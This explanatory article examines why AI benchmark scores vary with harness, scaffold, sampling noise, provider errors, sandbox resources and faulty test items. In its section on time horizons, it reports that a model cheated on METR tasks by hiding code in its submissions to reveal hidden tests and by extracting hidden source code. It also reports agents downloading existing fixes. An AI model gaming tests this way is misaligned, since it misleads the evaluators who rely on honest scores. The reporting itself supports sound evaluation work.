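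Score feedback also matters when evaluators compare models with people. Inspect has a version of its harness for human testers, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* documents an option, off by default, that lets them check their score while they work. If the evaluator turns it on for the people but gives the model a single attempt, or does the reverse, part of any difference in their scores will come from the feedback.

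## What else in a run can pass for a difference between models?

Two models can have the same tools, token budget and submission rules and still get different scores for reasons unrelated to their ability. One may have had a lucky run, a bad connection or too little memory in its sandbox. The test may also contain errors that lower one model's score more than the other's.

### Chance

Suppose a model solves a share p of n problems. The standard error of this score is roughly how far it typically lies from the average the model would get over many similar sets of problems:

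√(p(1 − p)/n).

FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, so for a model that solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/43) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, in this case from about 35% to 65%. Other benchmarks are more precise because they have more problems:

| Benchmark | Problems | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval |
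|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, all public problems | 12 | 14.4 points | ±28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, private | 41 | 7.8 points | ±15 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 points | ±7 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, private | 285 | 3.0 points | ±6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 points | ±4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public | 731 | 1.8 points | ±4 |

The simple interval is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 40 out of 41 on Tier 4, it would extend past 100%. The Wilson interval, which suits extreme scores better, runs from about 87% to 99.6%.

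The formula also assumes that the problems are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of MGSM, which has 250 distinct questions, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500. A model that fails a question in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

### What repeated runs can fix

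A score varies partly because another set of problems might have been easier or harder, and partly because the model may answer the same problem differently each time. Running the test again reduces only the second kind of variation. With K runs per problem,

(standard error)² = (V + W/K)/n,

where V measures how much the model's chance of success varies between problems, and W is the average variance of its results on a single problem. In one of Miller's examples, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. With 43 such problems, the standard error is 7.6 points after one run and 5.4 points after four. However many runs follow, it never drops below 4.4.

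That remaining uncertainty matters only if we want to know how the model would do on similar problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that it can be ignored if we care only about the particular problems, for example if we want the Erdős problems solved.

Small differences between runs can grow at many points as an agent works. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs for each combination of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. The best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agent then pursued a different solution.

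Two runs usually differ by less than the range over ten runs. With the study's typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, they differ by about 1.7 points on average. That is still enough to account for many of the 2- or 3-point improvements that developers announce after a single run.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, doesn't eliminate variation between runs. Rounding and the way servers group requests can still change the output, and in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests the scores varied about as much as before. Using temperature 0 can also change what the evaluation measures. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0 on the same scaffold.

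Repeated runs also show how reliable a model is. On the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

### Comparing models on the same problems

When two models attempt the same problems, an evaluator can compare them problem by problem. In this invented example, model A solves 60 of 100 problems and model B solves 50, but the overlap between them differs:

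| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve it | 48 | 30 |
| Only A solves it | 12 | 30 |
| Only B solves it | 2 | 20 |
| Neither solves it | 38 | 20 |
| Difference | 10 points | 10 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 3.6 points | 7.0 points |

If a is the share of problems that only A solves and b the share that only B solves, the standard error of the difference is

√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n).

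The gap is 2.8 standard errors in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Only the first exceeds the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. Someone with only the two percentages would have to assume the larger standard error in both cases.

Pairing works best when the evaluator also averages several runs. Wang estimates that without either method, two typical models must differ by about 12 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the gap to be significant. Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to 2–4. With a single run per model, the paired standard error is usually close to that of one model's score. On the 41 private Tier 4 problems, two models near 50% would then need to differ by about seven problems for the gap to be significant.

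Pairing two models' results by problem can add information to a comparison of their total scores. GPT-5.2 Pro set a record by solving 15 of the 48 private problems then in FrontierMath Tier 4, while the previous best score was nine. Without pairing, that gap is 1.4 standard errors. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* also reports that all earlier models together had solved 13 problems, and that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of them. The previous record holder can therefore have solved at most two problems that GPT-5.2 Pro missed.

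If the two models were equally strong, each problem that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. A split at least as uneven as 6 to 0 would then happen by chance about 3% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. The true split lies somewhere in this range, so GPT-5.2 Pro was probably better, but one run of each model isn't enough to be sure.

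### The connection to the model

Most evaluators reach a model over the internet, and connection failures can look like the model's own mistakes. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because requests from Epoch's usual scaffold kept timing out.

The provider's effect on scores is easy to test with open models, because many companies run the same model and sell access to it. In late 2025, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs per provider. Every model's score varied by provider, some more than others.

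Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, especially for GLM-4.6. Others sent empty replies or stopped partway through an answer. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras allowed shorter replies than they advertised, which cut off long reasoning. The service that relayed requests to Amazon Bedrock didn't pass on the right reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss-120B performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

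Epoch AI retried failed questions up to three times, then marked them wrong. For its published scores, it normally makes sure no errors remain, so the experiment shows larger gaps than a careful evaluation would. But retrying only helps when the harness detects the failure, and a cut-off reply can look like an ordinary wrong answer. Providers also served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is unfortunate because evaluators are under the most pressure to test a model when it has just come out.

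The same thing happened on FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025. Network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems, and these generally counted as wrong. The model solved one problem, for a score of 2%. It would have scored 19% if it had also solved all eight, although its record on the other 40 makes that very unlikely. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4, with three problems marked wrong after at least ten retries each. Without errors, it would have scored between 19% and 25%.

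The software interface can also affect a model's score. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one that most providers offer. This is a developer's figure for its own product, but it suggests that using one interface for every model may put some at a disadvantage.

Prompts had less visible effects. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by a similar amount when the settings stayed the same. But with only 198 questions, a real effect of 2 or 3 points from prompts would be hard to detect.

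### The machine the agent works on

A coding agent's score can depend on the hardware because the agent installs packages, compiles programs and runs tests on the evaluator's computer, whereas a single-question test requires almost nothing from it.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Its system guaranteed each sandbox the recommended resources but shut it down as soon as it exceeded them, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's system allowed such spikes.

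Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to 3 times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent must have been solving tasks it couldn't solve before. In one task, some models start by installing standard data-science packages, and with a tight limit, the sandbox runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

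More memory favors some ways of working over others, so the amount of memory can affect a comparison even when both models run on identical machines. The effect is probably smaller on most software benchmarks. When Anthropic gave agents up to five times as much memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs on each, the score rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models.

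Slow servers can also affect scores when runs have time limits. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because response times depend on traffic, but it hasn't measured this. It advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

Some tasks don't run on a given evaluator's machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks for this reason, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaving out Epoch AI's 16 tasks would barely change GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard, from 59.9% to 59.8%.

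### Faulty problems and graders

More runs and better machines can't correct an error in the answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in June and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. All scores rose and rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

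One would expect this if the errors mostly blocked all models alike. Impossible problems lower every model's score and narrow the gaps between models. If 30% of the problems are impossible, a 10-point lead on the solvable ones shrinks to 7 points overall.

The correction also casts doubt on older conclusions about what models couldn't do, such as Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that less than 70% of Tiers 1–3 was within reach. Epoch AI has since corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. A model can't get credit on a problem with a wrong stored answer unless it gives the same wrong answer, so errors in the benchmark probably explain part of the apparent limit.

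Faults in a grader or a problem don't always affect models equally. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, and that another problem was wrongly worded. Regrading the first problem raised only OpenAI models' scores. Epoch AI reran the second for every model that had scored over 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Each problem was worth about 2 points.

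Software benchmarks have a related weakness. Their tests usually come from real projects, where programmers wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a model can fix the bug correctly and still fail because it chose another name.

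A model trained on the original fix may have learned names that the tests require but the task doesn't mention. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In another task, the tests required an unmentioned parameter, `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned this parameter from a later version of the software. Because of faults like these, a difference in training data can look like a difference in programming skill.

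OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents then investigated under human supervision. That investigation found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. Any broken tasks that the filter missed would raise the total.

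Some of the faults make tasks too hard. The tests may demand a particular implementation or check requirements that the description leaves out, or the description may mislead the model. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The net effect could therefore be to raise or lower a score.

The best models had reached 80.3% on these tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes could be due to weak tests, memory, or fixes that the agents looked up. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reports that two models lost 14 and 21 points on the benchmark when it blocked access to existing fixes. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

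### One model with three time horizons

The evaluator also has to decide how to count a run in which the model cheats. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different 50% time horizons from the same runs. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested on its standard ReAct harness. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

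| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The results differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Changing a few results on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot, and leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

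Each rule also has a bias. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't existed. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the runs out inflates the score if the model tends to cheat when it is stuck, because the remaining tasks are then the ones it found easier.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the general trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced different figures.

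## How much does the score change when only the scaffold changes?

Switching between well-maintained scaffolds usually changes a strong model's score on software tasks by less than 5 percentage points, which is often no more than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. The change can exceed 20 points with a small model or with a scaffold that discards something the model needs later. Costs often vary more between scaffolds than scores do.

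Studies of this question keep the model and tasks fixed and replace the scaffold. Most replace the whole scaffold at once, so they can measure its overall effect on the score but rarely show which part caused it.

### Large changes

In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) tested three small open models with six scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination once per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

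| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 61 | 57 | 22 | 39 | 19 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 23 | 28 |
| Devstral Small | 54 | 44 | 22 | 31 | 17 | 27 |

For the same model, the best and worst scaffolds differ by 28 to 44 points. Part of this gap comes from AutoCodeRover and Agentless, which take the model through fixed stages instead of letting it choose its own actions. Zhao and colleagues also ran both without some of their usual testing steps. Without these two scaffolds, the gap falls to 9 points for GLM-4.7-Flash but is still 41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 32 for Devstral Small.

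The Qwen gap comes from SWE-agent. Of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 78 failures with SWE-agent, 95% ended in unproductive repetition or at a limit. But SWE-agent isn't simply a bad scaffold, since it tied for the best result when running GLM-4.7-Flash. Qwen3-Coder-Next would rank last of the three models in an evaluation that used only SWE-agent, and first in one that used only OpenHands.

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on long projects, such as building a board game in stages. It compared its own scaffold with toolkits from Anthropic and OpenAI on ten scenarios. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 50.8% in the paper's scaffold and 71.3% in Anthropic's, a gain of 20.5 points. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's. The models' ranking also depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.2 was 6.6 points ahead of Claude in the paper's scaffold but 17.8 points behind in Anthropic's. However,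 each scenario is worth 10 points of the average, so two scenarios that went from complete failure to full marks would account for nearly all of Claude's gain.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) was a broader study, with 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, it compared a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that kind of task. The specialized scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations in research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified. If the two scaffolds were equally good, the specialized one would do at least this well by chance about 7% and 0.3% of the time, respectively. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, although they share the same tasks.

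On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better with one called SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues also cite a ninefold difference in cost on this benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse costing $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct costing $171, while accuracy differed by 2 points. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, these differences reflect the models and their prices as well as the scaffolds.

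The same project also varied reasoning effort while keeping the scaffold fixed. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as lower accuracy in most runs, but the count includes ties. If effort made no difference, ties would push the "equal or lower" group above half, because the other comparisons would split about evenly. The result therefore shows that extra effort often failed to help, but it doesn't show that it reduced accuracy. For the Claude models, "high" effort also meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, a quarter of what McFadyen and colleagues later allowed per call.

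According to Epoch AI, switching the scaffold changes the score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, presumably in percentage points. These figures are for the pair of scaffolds whose scores differ most, and Epoch AI gives no margin of error for them. It considers the scaffold the biggest influence on agentic benchmarks, especially for weaker models.

In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro with nine agent frameworks on 23 benchmarks. Average correctness ranged from about 42% to 77% across the frameworks. That 35-point gap is very large for an average over so many benchmarks, though they call it limited because planning and tool use varied even more.

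*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two versions of a scaffold that kept the same record of the run. The first gave the model the full conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent stalled or repeated itself. With a context window of only 20,480 tokens, the agent solved 43 of 169 software tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. The same change also helped three other models.

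### Small changes

When a study runs each combination once, nobody can tell a scaffold effect from ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, addressed this by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold and comparing the two kinds of change. They tested seven models, from small Qwen models to Claude Opus 5.5, in three scaffolds:

- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has long instructions, specialized file tools and automatic compaction.
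- OpenCode is an open-source product with similar features.
- mini-SWE-agent has a single command-line tool and no compaction, and consists of about 100 lines of Python.

All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 445 other tasks. The agents had no internet access, because in early tests they had downloaded the existing fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs.

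On the hard tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold, while switching models changed 26%. Agents also edited almost the same files after a scaffold change as after a rerun, whereas switching models changed the files more often. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The near tie is surprising because these two scaffolds send the model the most and the least text per turn.

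Two combinations did show a substantial effect. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds. A limit on the length of each reply probably explains a good part of this gap. When the model hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs, though the increase was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode instead scored highest, 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

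*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired many faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and then ran three open models in three scaffolds on the 642 tasks that remained. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether runs succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between individual runs. However, these percentages depend on the choice of models, and all three solved at least 84% of the tasks in every scaffold.

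Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the scaffold changed a model's score by at most 8 points, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18 for that gap. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks than its pass rates imply, and by those counts the largest gap would be 10 points.

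*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared developers' own toolkits with a neutral one by running Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's toolkit, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex toolkit, and both models in the same neutral toolkit. On 80 private tasks, neither developer's toolkit had a clear advantage on average, although the effect seemed to depend on the type of task. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, describes a similar result from HarnessTax, a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and Arena. They ran seven models three times on each of 60 tasks, and the choice between Claude Code, Codex and a minimal scaffold called Pi changed pass rates by only a few points.

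The table lists the main comparisons. Its fifth column gives the gap between a single model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds, except where noted.

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Tasks | Change in score | Noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 3, small | 6 | 100 | 28 to 44 points | None, one run each |
| Li and colleagues | 6 | 3 | 10 scenarios | 1 to 24 points | None given with the scores |
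| Kapoor and colleagues | 12 comparisons per benchmark | 2 | 2 benchmarks | Specialized scaffold ahead in 9 and 11 of 12 | None given with the counts |
| Epoch AI | GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking | Not stated | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 and 15 points | None given |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9 | 23 benchmarks | 35 points | None given with the range |
| Lewis | 4 | 2 versions of one | 169 | 17 points in the main comparison | Same direction in 3 more models |
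| Liu and Han | 7 | 3 | 45 hard, 445 others | Up to 14 points on the hard tasks, up to 9 on the others | Reruns, 90% intervals |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 642 | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points | 95% intervals, one counted run per task |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50 | 2 and 8 points | 95% intervals |
| Arjmandi | 2 in the main comparisons | Developer's and neutral | 80 | No clear average difference | Paired comparison |

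### Changes in cost

A scaffold can greatly change the cost of a run without clearly changing the score. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Over two runs, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the average cost of a run differed by only 8% between scaffolds.

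Much of the difference comes from text that the scaffold resends at every turn. The instructions and tool descriptions take about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Over 100 turns, Claude Code's add up to 1.66 million input tokens, although caching makes most of them cheap. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest prompt, because it took 141 turns, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the history grew with each turn.

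Vats and Golev report that Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, about 41 times as many. The Goose figure works out to roughly 13,500 tokens per run, or 750 per turn. Even mini-SWE-agent's very short instructions are longer than 750 tokens, and Goose also loads a list of the project's files in advance. Goose's counter may therefore have left out text that Goose sent again. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in token counting may contribute to the gap.

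Smaller differences in token use are easier to believe. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but they found almost no difference between scaffolds for GLM-5.3. Zhao and colleagues used the same token counter throughout and measured differences of 9 to 18 times among scaffolds that let the model work in a loop. Their figures include failed runs, so token use looks especially high for scaffolds in which the model often gets stuck.

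### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games and play through their levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the organization's Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, for $19,000.

The harnesses differ in what the model retains from earlier in the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the evaluator can't read, and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

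Suppose the model finds that blue tiles open doors, and its reasoning includes an untested idea that red tiles close them, but it writes down only the rule about blue tiles. With the Standard harness, the idea about red tiles and any half-finished plan may be gone by the time they would be useful, whereas the Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning that contained them, at least until compaction shortens it.

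OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score tripled when the harness retained reasoning and used compaction. With OpenAI's harness, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which none of the leading models on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Preserved reasoning may not be the main reason for Astra's gain. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", which should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit probably comes from a fuller record of the game so far, including anything the model wrote in its ordinary replies.

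A larger budget doesn't explain the gap either, because the higher-scoring run was cheaper. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast. With the Standard harness, the model may have spent many of its tokens working out things it had already understood.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra still leads by 55 points on these games. The other 37 points come from changing Astra's harness, so the reports greatly overstated the improvement between models.

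### o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

An older gap on FrontierMath is less informative. OpenAI reported scores of 32% for o3-mini and 25% for o3, but Epoch AI measured 11% and about 10% when it tested the released models in 2025. The differences of 21 and 15 points are too large to be due to chance, because a score of 10% on the roughly 290 private problems that existed then has a standard error of less than 2 points.

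OpenAI used its own scaffold, which may have contributed to the gap between its o3 score and Epoch AI's, but other things also differed. OpenAI announced its result in December 2024, months before o3's release, so Epoch AI may have tested a different version. The problem set grew between the two tests, and OpenAI may have allowed much more computation. GPT-5 later gained only a little from a tenfold budget, which suggests that Epoch AI's token limit alone would not explain the gap, but o3 may have responded differently.

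The Python tool is unlikely to explain the difference in scores, because o3-mini had it both in the OpenAI run that scored 32% and in Epoch AI's harness. OpenAI also had access to many of the solutions, which raises a further doubt about the comparison. The later check with GPT-5.4 Pro can't settle that doubt for these older models.

To isolate the scaffold's effect, someone would have to run the same version of each model on the same problems in both scaffolds, with the same budget. Epoch AI had neither OpenAI's internal scaffold nor the December version of o3. The episode shows that two organizations can publish very different scores under the same model name, but not how much of the difference comes from the scaffold.

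### Why the studies disagree

Chance explains some of the smaller gaps. In Liu and Han's study, two scaffolds typically got different results on 13% of tasks. At that rate, the standard error of the difference between two equally good scaffolds' scores is 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 3.6 points for 100. Reporting the gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds makes the effect of chance larger. If six equally good scaffolds each ran once on 100 tasks, the best would typically beat the worst by about 6 points. Chance could therefore easily explain gaps of a few points on 50 tasks, but not Zhao and colleagues' gaps of 28 to 44 points.

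A statistically significant difference between scaffolds can disappear when runs are combined. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on their larger set of tasks. In the first run, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, no difference was significant. The 14-point gap they found on the hard tasks persisted in a second run, but it was the largest of many comparisons and nearly disappeared on the other 445 tasks.

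The size of the gap also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Zhao and colleagues and Liu and Han both tested OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Between these two scaffolds, Zhao and colleagues' gaps shrink to 4 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 2 for GLM-4.7-Flash, although Devstral Small's is still 22. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from scaffolds that only one of them tested.

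Stronger models seem to depend less on the scaffold when they write software. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task. A strong model without an editing tool can write a file from the command line, and it is more likely to detect when an approach isn't working. Small models get stuck more easily, so reminders, error messages and limits affect them more.

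Model strength only partly explains how much the scaffold matters. A strong model near the top of a benchmark has little room to improve. GLM-5.3 scored about 96% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 in every scaffold, so even a perfect scaffold could have added only about 4 points. On the 51 hardest tasks in that benchmark, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 depending on the scaffold, a wider range in percentage terms than on the full set. Small models don't always depend heavily on the scaffold. In Liu and Han's study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's scores differed by less than 5 points on the larger set. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of scaffold.

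That last case probably depends on where the model's progress is stored. In a software task, much of it is saved in the files. An agent that forgets why it changed a function can open the file or run the tests again. In an unfamiliar game, the rules that the model has worked out exist only in its context, so a scaffold that discards them hurts performance much more. This would explain why the reported gains on SWE-bench Verified are small. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of at most 3% there from its Responses API, the interface it used in its ARC-AGI-3 harness.

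Longer tasks should increase the effect because they are more likely to fill the context window, but the evidence is mixed. Lewis found a large effect with a very short window, but the better version of the scaffold also intervened when the agent got stuck, so shortening old results may not explain the whole effect. In Liu and Han's study, 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts at the hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent ended because the conversation no longer fitted in the context window. The model also failed most of those tasks in scaffolds with compaction, so running out of context can be a symptom of a run that was already failing.

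Training on a particular scaffold can matter for some models. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on recordings from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the original models varied much less. Devstral Small, which Mistral developed with the company behind OpenHands, did best in OpenHands. Claude 4.5 Opus's 20.5-point gain in Anthropic's toolkit may have a similar cause, or the toolkit may simply be good for long projects. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 also gained about 9 to 11 points in it. Li and colleagues suggest that those models' developers may have trained them for the toolkit, but the study's data can't confirm this.

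In newer studies, models score little or no better in their developers' own scaffolds. Arjmandi found no clear average benefit from either Anthropic's toolkit or OpenAI's. On Liu and Han's larger set, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other scaffolds, but the difference was not significant. On the hard tasks, it scored slightly lower in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score in DeepSeek's own scaffold was within the range of its scores in the other three. This may be because developers now train their models on a wider variety of scaffolds, but none of these studies tests that explanation.

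Unequal limits are another possible cause. Zhao and colleagues gave every combination the same limit on output tokens, but the scaffolds also had their own limits on steps and time, and the researchers adjusted some of these when runs took too long. Some runs that failed could have succeeded with more steps or time. The limits probably don't explain all of Qwen3-Coder-Next's trouble in SWE-agent, where the model already made more calls than in any other scaffold. Vats and Golev limited two scaffolds to 40 turns but could not limit OpenCode. Most OpenCode runs stayed below 40 turns, so this probably had little effect on the scores.

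Finally, an apparent scaffold effect may be an integration error. In one study that Liu and Han cite, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Kapoor and colleagues found a benchmark whose instructions were to return an empty answer if the agent couldn't find the information, while the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation, which was scored as their answer. Kapoor and colleagues also discarded a customer-service scaffold because its worked examples came from the test. Errors like these could account for part of the 35-point range that Wang and colleagues measured across nine frameworks, and an evaluator can find them only by reading the logs.

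## Which harness suits which purpose, and what should be reported?

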